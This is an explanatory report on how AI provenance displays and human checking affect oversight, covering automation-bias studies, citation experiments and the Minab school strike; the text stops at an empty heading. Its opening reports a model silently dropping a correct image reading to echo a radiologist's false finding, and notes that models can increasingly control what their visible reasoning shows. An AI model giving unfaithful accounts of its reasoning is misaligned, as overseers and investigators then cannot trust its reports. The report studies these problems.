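The reasoning that many models write out before or alongside an answer is not always an accurate record of where the answer came from. In the medical pilot, Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm in one image kept their normal dome shape. After reading the radiologist's false finding, it described "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" and noted that it agreed with the radiologist. It did not mention that it had changed its description, so someone who read only the second explanation would think the model had seen the problem in the image.

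Eleven combinations of model and condition included cases where the model abandoned a correct answer. In ten of them, none of the explanations mentioned a disagreement with the false finding, and most cited the image as the basis for the new answer. Roy and colleagues had one language model label the explanations, and no human checked its labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Research agents show a similar weakness. Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 study, VERITAS, which found that the written reasoning of two search agents did not always match the searches they ran, the information they found or the answers they gave.

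The problem may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats investigating incidents as one purpose of oversight. An investigator who relied on the model's explanation could miss the source that changed its answer.

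A model's written reasoning can still provide leads. If it mentions the allied report, a reviewer can check whether the software supplied that report and what it contained. But a log of the messages is better evidence of what the model received and when. In the diaphragm case, the log would show a normal reading, then the radiologist's sentence, then the opposite reading. The log would not prove that the sentence caused the change, but the reviewer could use it to identify what to remove before asking the model again.

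## Why do people accept automated conclusions without checking?

The records described so far are useful only if reviewers consult them. Psychologists studied people's failure to check automated advice in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, because pilots had both the advice and the instruments to check it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, distinguishes two mistakes that automation bias can cause. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. An error of commission happens when a person follows wrong automated advice without checking it against other evidence, or despite contradictory evidence.

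The officer in the warehouse case could make an error of omission by overlooking the age of the site image because no warning appeared. The officer could also make an error of commission by approving the 88% assessment while a live drone picture on the next screen showed sofas going into the building.

### Simulated flights

Skitka's group and the psychologist Kathleen Mosier gave 80 students a simple flight simulation on a screen with four parts. In the first, students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took constant attention. The second was a map with points where they had to report their position, and the third showed gauges that sometimes went into a red zone. For half the students, the fourth contained an automated aid that reported events and indicated which button to press.

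The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Of the 100 events in a little over an hour, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave wrong instructions for 6.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The correct reading was on the same screen each time, and the students knew it was reliable. Designers of provenance displays therefore can't assume that people will act on accurate evidence just because it is in plain view.

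Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these results. On average, students thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors.

### Not looking or not believing

The students might have read the gauges and trusted the aid more, or they might not have read the gauges at all. To find out which was more likely, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

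Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Some consistently leaned toward one source, but the average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), so as a group they had no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than reading them and dismissing them.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the written scenario had no joystick task and showed both readings and their reliability next to every choice. The evidence does suggest that conflicting information influences people more when it is presented with the decision than when they have to look for it.

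In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias largely in terms of attention. People doing several tasks at once tend to neglect the one that the automation seems to be handling. They may also look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. If they are right, a log showing that the officer opened the agent's report does not establish that the officer absorbed it.

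Skitka found that students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than students without it. This result doesn't neatly fit the account above, because any attention they saved on the gauges did not visibly improve their flying.

In two more of Skitka's scenarios, students showed a different tendency, to act rather than do nothing. When a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about whether a nuclear reactor was overheating, students tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting it down, especially if doing nothing could release radioactivity. In a scenario about a car with possible engine trouble, they preferred to pull over, but not in a dangerous neighbourhood. An officer could likewise favour a strike because waiting feels like doing nothing, particularly if someone might move the weapons.

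### Training, colleagues and accountability

In a second flight experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Skitka tested four possible remedies, and the aid again made 12 mistakes in each setting.

| Remedy | Errors of omission | Errors of commission |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | No significant change | No significant change |
| The word "Verify" beside every instruction | No significant change | No significant change |
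| Telling people that they must check | No significant change | No significant change |
| Teaching people about both kinds of error | No significant change | 2.59 out of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training |

Even after the most successful training, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The "Verify" prompt understandably failed, since it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions and did not show which ones to check. Co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they monitored the screen, so a partner with no other task might have helped more. In a military command, however, the person giving a second signature is likely to have other work too.

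Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that careful pilots take responsibility seriously. An organisation that requires an officer to sign for a decision can't be sure that the officer will feel responsible for it.

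When they described their decisions, the pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who recalls seeing confirmation from a second source could therefore be sincere but mistaken. After a bad strike, investigators would need a record of what was on the screen as well as the officer's account.

Medical experts also defer to automated conclusions. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong automated recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced ones were more likely to follow the advice.

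Sometimes the organisation has encouraged people to accept the system's output. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faulty automated identification of aircraft and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats organisations as one of three influences on automation bias, along with users and technical design. Retraining the operators would not be enough if they were still under standing orders to trust the system.

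### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn also tested how experience with AI affects reliance on it. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, partly hidden images of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, respondents then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

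The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

But these figures measure how often people switched answers, and switching from a wrong answer to a right one is not an error. On the practice rounds, the average respondent identified 2.65 of 5 aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice. The 16% figure is also uncertain because few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

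There is better evidence that experience helped people who had done badly in practice. When AI advice could either correct or spoil their answer, those with the least AI background used it well about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. On easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and background and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because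 it divides the same errors by all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

West Point's training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI. Cadets are also an unusual group who expect to use such systems in their work.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from sources described as extensively tested and 4.6% from sources described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that people with some training will use source descriptors, which is encouraging. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label did not help the cadets choose correctly. It could do harm if the warehouse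 system were described on the officer's screen as "extensively tested" when it was not.

### When checking is worth the cost

Failing to check is sometimes a reasonable choice. Nobody can verify everything, and checking one conclusion leaves less time for the next. In simple economic terms, a check is worthwhile if:

c < p × d × L

Here c is the time and effort the check takes, p is the chance that the conclusion is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error in time to act on it, and L is the loss if the error goes through.

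Suppose the officer needs 15 minutes to read the three warehouse reports, thinks the system is wrong 2% of the time, and has a 50% chance of spotting the shared origin if there is one. The check is worthwhile if preventing a wrong approval is worth more than 15 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, of work. A display that cut the reading time to one minute would lower that threshold to 100 minutes.

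A mistaken strike could kill people, so the check is worth making in both cases. But the officer may weigh the decision differently, because the 15 minutes come out of their own shift while the queue grows, and most of the harm from a mistake would fall on whoever is in the building. The officer also has to guess p, and three reports that seem independent would make that guess too low. False corroboration makes the conclusion less reliable and also gives the officer less reason to check it.

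A system's good record can have a similar effect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The inequality predicts this, because a low p makes each check less worthwhile. As a result, people are least prepared to catch the few errors that remain.

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the exit. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the payment for good performance. All three affected overreliance, or accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions, and Vasconcelos and colleagues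 take this as evidence that people choose whether to engage with them. Fok and Weld, also in 2023, argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer.

Students in the flight experiments followed most of the wrong instructions, even though checking a gauge took only a glance. The inequality could still hold for them, because a mistake also had little consequence. The pilots' results are harder to explain this way, because being held accountable should have increased their loss from a mistake. Either the loss did not feel real in a simulator, or the pilots never considered whether to check. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account makes the second explanation plausible.

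Making the agent's report quicker to open helps an officer who is deciding whether reading it is worth the time and effort, but not one who never thinks of opening it. For that officer, the system needs to show the problem while the decision is being made, for example by displaying "one original source" beside the 88%.

### Checking current AI systems

Chatbot users often have nothing on the same screen to check an answer against. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people catch false answers from AI systems while working on something else. It separates skepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). People can be suspicious of an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error.

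Most researchers have measured only reliance, the last step. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine it, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So if people accept fewer wrong answers after seeing a warning, it is often unclear whether they checked more or just became more suspicious.

General warnings have had weak and mixed effects. Telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. More specific information looks more promising. In one study of three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors. Similarly, in Skitka's flight experiment, teaching students about particular errors worked better than just telling them to check.

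Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while citing sources is associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. They suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete. Users' satisfaction is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. In one shopping experiment, people choosing a car reported being more satisfied with a language model than with ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

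Even professionals with a clear duty to check have failed to. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for submitting documents with legal citations that AI had made up. Looking up a case usually takes minutes, and a lawyer who is caught can lose money and reputation, so checking was easily worth the time. The lawyers may have thought the chance of an invented case was close to zero, or not thought about it at all.

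### Rejecting correct advice

People can also trust a system too little. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion: people reject automated advice in favour of their own judgment, even when there is evidence that the advice is better. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

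Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. However, those percentages probably count as rejections many cases where people kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds where the cadet already agreed with the AI.

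The paper acknowledges that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in their own judgment rather than because they distrusted the AI. Its figures therefore cannot show how common algorithm aversion is, although the *Vincennes* case shows how much harm it can do.

Skitka's first experiment better shows what people lose by ignoring a useful aid. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events it handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. Overall, students with the aid gave 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. A student who ignored the aid completely because of the warning would have avoided about 6 errors but lost about 11 correct responses.

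The officer could likewise leave a weapons store in use by rejecting a sound estimate out of general suspicion. An officer who rejects many recommendations is not necessarily a better overseer than one who rejects few. To compare them, someone has to find out which recommendations were right.

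## Does showing people the sources improve their judgment?

Showing people the sources helps only if they reject more wrong conclusions without also rejecting many more right ones. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same AI answers with different information about the sources, but their measures vary widely. Some recorded what people clicked on or asked them how much they trusted an answer, while others counted the errors people caught or scored their final decisions.

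A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another, since the officer in the warehouse case might trust the 88% figure less and still approve it.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small numeral that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. For nearly half of the people who saw citations, the addresses were picked at random from those for other participants' questions.

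Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

The study's conclusion that even random citations raise trust rests on weak evidence. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than two points, so a gap of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes every difference look more certain than it is. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of medical research, warns about the same problem when one clinician assesses several cases.

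The researchers found even the relevant citations by running each finished answer through a search engine and attaching the top results. People therefore gave the chatbot credit for pages it had not used.

Participants hovered over a citation in about 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976), and they trusted those answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people may be more likely to check answers they already doubt, so the result does not show that checking reduces trust. Hovering over an irrelevant citation did not make people trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

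Warren, Eser and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong, some dangerously. The false drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose. Depending on the group, the screenshot also had source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither.

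On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. The choice of display made little difference. But people who saw a statement of high confidence gave an average rating of 3.77, while those who saw a statement of low confidence gave 3.62. That gap is about as large as the one between right and wrong answers, even though the researchers assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right.

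The displays no longer affected trust once people learned whether the answer was correct. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy matters most to users. This finding is of little help to the officer, who has to decide before anyone knows whether the warehouse holds weapons.

### How often people look

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that most people say they verify AI answers at least some of the time. People may check less often than they report. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Four of the answers included links to sources. Of the participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one for each of the four answers.

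Sixteen other people had used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts aloud to the researchers. They clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but people may also check sources more often when someone is listening. A supervised trial of a new display could therefore overstate how often officers would use it on an ordinary shift.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as checking. Ding and colleagues count a hover that reveals a web address. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a small study of students using nine AI systems. It treats a hover as light inspection and a click as deep verification, although a person can click without reading the page.

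### Catching wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also measured whether people gave the right answer. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, such as whether skin or lungs contain a higher percentage of water. Theta was right half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

The first two columns of figures below show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two are calculated from them and show how often people would be right overall with an AI that was right 50% or 90% of the time.

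| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | People right overall, AI 50% accurate | People right overall, AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as intended, but people with links still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. When people saw both links and an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

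The links-only display catches the most errors, but it is not always the best choice. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, adding an explanation would produce more correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. However, overall accuracy is a poor guide for the officer because it weights a mistaken strike the same as an unnecessary request for a new image.

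When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but did not click. Clicking may not have caused the whole difference, since more careful people may click more. People who clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Commercial systems' citations often fall short of that standard.

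When the AI was wrong, links also raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though most of those answers were still incorrect. A survey of confidence alone would not have shown that people detected more errors with links, or how many errors remained.

### Source text or an AI explanation

Most of Kim's participants never opened a source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people do look. The researchers asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of these answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers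 excluded responses from people who had not opened this material often enough.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this hides a large difference in how many errors they caught. If *e* is the share of wrong answers that a group rejected, then:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2*e* − 1)

Acceptance is the share of all answers that the group accepted, and 0.3 is the share of all answers that were wrong. The explanation group's accuracy was 80.8% and its acceptance was 86.5%, so *e* is about 41%. The same calculation for the other groups gives the approximate figures in the second and third rows below.

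| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People who read the source text caught roughly twice as many errors as people who read an explanation. The explanation group was the fastest and trusted the AI most. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, as the officer assumed in the earlier example, the same rates would make the explanation group the most accurate overall, though it would still miss most of the errors. Its accuracy would be about 97%, compared with 91% for people who read the full article.

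Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to write explanations justifying each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have worked better.

The three paragraphs saved time, but people who saw them rejected more correct answers than those with the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain everything they needed. For answers that combined several facts, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over the paragraph group could have been due to chance. An officer who asks whether three reports share an origin also has to compare several passages, so a short extract from each report might leave out the detail that connects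 them.

### Contradictions and red marks

People can sometimes spot an error without opening a source if the answer contradicts itself. In Kim's experiment, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. Even though the conflicting statements were in the same paragraph, people agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally and involved only three questions, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

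Software could find such conflicts and point them out. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a similar display for data analysis. In one of their examples, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of a shop's visitors abandoned their purchases. Moving the mouse over this figure opens a panel with the steps that produced it. The software selected visitors from South Africa who used mobile devices, found that 67.3% had put something in their basket and 36% had reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. A reader can see that 31.3% is a share of all these visitors, not only of those who put something in their basket.

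People can read this form of lineage without knowing how to program. Commercial chatbots often show computer code instead, so Law and colleagues compared three groups of 30 people. One group saw the panel of steps, which the researchers call a citation, another saw code, and the third saw neither. Everyone rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

In the first experiment, all ten statements were true. The average rating was 2.55 with the steps, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. The higher ratings were justified, but a display that made people believe everything would have produced the same result.

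Law and colleagues therefore planted errors in four of the ten statements for a second experiment with 90 new people. Two of the four misreported a correct result, for example by giving a ratio of 1,844 as "over 2,000". The other two relied on a calculation with a missing step. One of these gave the share of visits that came from email for people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had included people of all ages.

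| Average rating | Steps with errors marked | Code | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six true statements | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Four false statements | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Reliability of the chatbot overall | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.37 |

These are the largest differences in any of the experiments, but people did not have to find the errors themselves. The panel was already open, and the display marked the false claims and the conflicting part of the panel in red. The experiment shows that people believe a correct warning beside the claim, but it cannot show how well they would do with the steps alone, because no group saw the steps without the red marks.

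The marks were also always right, because the researchers had planted the errors. An automatic checker would miss some errors and flag some true claims. Someone who learned to rely on the red marks might stop examining unmarked claims, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulation missed problems that their aid did not flag.

Showing a complete derivation can reassure people who can't follow it. Four of the chatbot's ten statements were false, but people who saw code rated the chatbot as more reliable than people who saw the marked steps did. One participant who saw code thought the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

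### Claim-by-claim evidence at NASA

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who signed up for online studies. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a provenance display with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, nearly all of whom had advanced degrees.

PaperTrail breaks an AI's answer and the papers behind it into separate claims, then matches them. When a user clicks a claim in the answer, the matching claim from a paper appears with its supporting evidence. Teal cards show relevant claims that the answer included, and red cards show those it left out. A bar at the top shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered. Ordinary citations can't reveal omissions, which are among the hardest errors for a reader to notice.

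Language models do the sorting and matching, so the display can be wrong too. In tests on two collections of scientific text, the system found 62% and 88% of the claims that earlier researchers had listed.

Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other, where clicking on a highlighted sentence opened the matching text from a paper. The tasks involved four papers about exploring and settling Mars. Participants edited a 300-word AI draft that compared the papers, then another that defended one of them against criticism. They had about 20 minutes for each task and could ask a chatbot about the papers.

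| Measure | Source highlights | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. The reliance score is based on edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the final version:

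reliance = 1 − edit distance ÷ number of words in the longer version

The software first reduces words to their basic forms and removes common ones such as "the", but it keeps "no" and "not". A score of 1 means that the participant made no changes that remain after this processing.

Suppose a draft says, "The building probably holds weapons." The reliance measure reduces this to four words: building, probably, hold, weapon. If an editor changes the sentence to "The building probably holds no weapons", the longer version has five words and the edit distance is 1, so reliance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the editor writes "Weapons are probably in the building", the edit distance is 3 and reliance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The first edit gets a much higher reliance score even though it reverses the conclusion and the second only rephrases it.

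The score therefore does not show whether anyone caught an error. Someone who checked every claim in an accurate draft and found nothing to change would get a 1, and so would someone who never read it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose the measure because they wanted to know whether people edited the text. To measure error detection, they would have needed drafts with known errors and a count of how many remained after editing.

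The study also can't establish why trust fell. People who found PaperTrail harder to use tended to trust the AI less, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two ratings. The trust questions asked only about the AI, but irritation with a cluttered screen could have affected how participants answered them. One participant complained of being able to read "only a line or two at a time". Alternatively, PaperTrail may have exposed weaknesses in the AI's answers.

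Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, nearly a third. Some had rushed through the tasks without using the interface or had typed gibberish, and others said that slow responses had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers chose whom to exclude without looking at the main results, which reduces the risk of bias. But this left only the 26 people who engaged with the displays, and in an operational setting, a reviewer who gives up on a slow display may still have to approve something.

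New questions took an average of about 90 seconds to answer, and more than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing, so it does not rule out that claim-by-claim evidence affects behaviour.

A similar gap appears in Blanchard and colleagues' review of AI advisors that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff. In one study it covers, measures that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Direct evidence about organisations' own advisors is rare, and most of the review's evidence comes from related settings such as search and quizzes.

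### Professionals and operational work

Few experiments have varied what professionals can see of an AI's sources. Of the studies covered here, PaperTrail comes closest to a test with working experts, but its participants were editing text about other people's papers and had little at stake. The evidence for intelligence analysts is even weaker, because the six who evaluated CISpaces watched a video of it and gave their opinions.

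Medical researchers have gone further in measuring results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya, about half of whom had help from a language model. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The trial compared officers with and without AI, so it did not measure the effect of showing them the AI's sources.

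The trial also shows that effects on final decisions are hard to measure when failures are rare. Even with thousands of patients, it could not rule out a modest benefit. A military command testing whether a source display prevented mistaken strikes would have far fewer cases and often no reliable way to learn which decisions were wrong. Simulated cases are more practical, but *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that an effect on written cases is only indirect evidence about patient care.

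Real, relevant links and readable source text have the best evidence of changing people's behaviour. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they had such links, and they caught far more errors with source text than with a one-sided AI explanation. Citation numbers and source icons changed people's impressions, but those experiments did not test decisions. PaperTrail reduced trust but did not detectably change editing. Red marks very strongly affected how accurate people thought a claim was. This would probably affect decisions too, but Law and colleagues did not test that.

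These effects will probably differ in size in operational work. In the experiments that counted errors, between 30% and 50% of the answers were wrong, so participants had frequent reminders to be careful. An officer using a system that is wrong 2% of the time would have far fewer reminders. Officers may also know much more about the subject and care more about the result, which could help them, but they may have less time and a superior waiting for their answer.

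The experiments also involved a different kind of error, which a person could usually catch by finding a source that contradicted the answer. In the warehouse case, all three reports support the conclusion, so reading them carefully might only make the officer more confident in the 88%. None of the experiments tested whether people notice when several sources share one origin.

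## What went wrong with target data before the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 120 children. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces hit the school by mistake (the article also ran in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, 2026). Central Command officers had worked out the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that labelled the school building as a military target.

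The case tests all four steps at which provenance can fail, because an analyst had reportedly recorded years earlier that the building was a school, and the targeting software reportedly displayed a warning that its data were old. The Pentagon had not published its investigation as of 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

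### The school and the number of dead

The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating the school from the base, according to the Times, and satellite images later showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

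*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the morning of the attack. When bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children early. Some children were still waiting when the missiles hit, and five parents died with them.

Counts of the dead vary:

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
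|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, by March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to the AP | 168 | No figure |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168 | 123 identified by name |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

CNN reported that 168 children were killed, while the AP gave 168 as the total number of dead. The AP's version fits better with the findings of Airwars, which spent months checking identities. The UN mission's figures match Airwars' list of names exactly, but it is unclear whether the mission made its own count or used the same list.

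### A note that never reached the target database

In June 2026, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran had noticed in 2019 that the site had become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting its entry.

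Manson's article has circulated under other newspapers' names. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation, credits The Wall Street Journal, although it has Manson's byline and mentions an unpublished document that Bloomberg had seen. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits the Los Angeles Times, which had carried the story. Counting Bloomberg, The Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times as separate sources would repeat the warehouse system's mistake.

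Other outlets have their own sources for parts of the story. A US official told the AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that agencies did not share the discovery widely enough. CNN's sources described a separate surveillance tool that picked up the changes, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These officials may all be describing one inquiry's findings. Their agreement is good evidence that the inquiry found such a note, but weaker evidence for details such as who else read it.

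### Why the databases did not match

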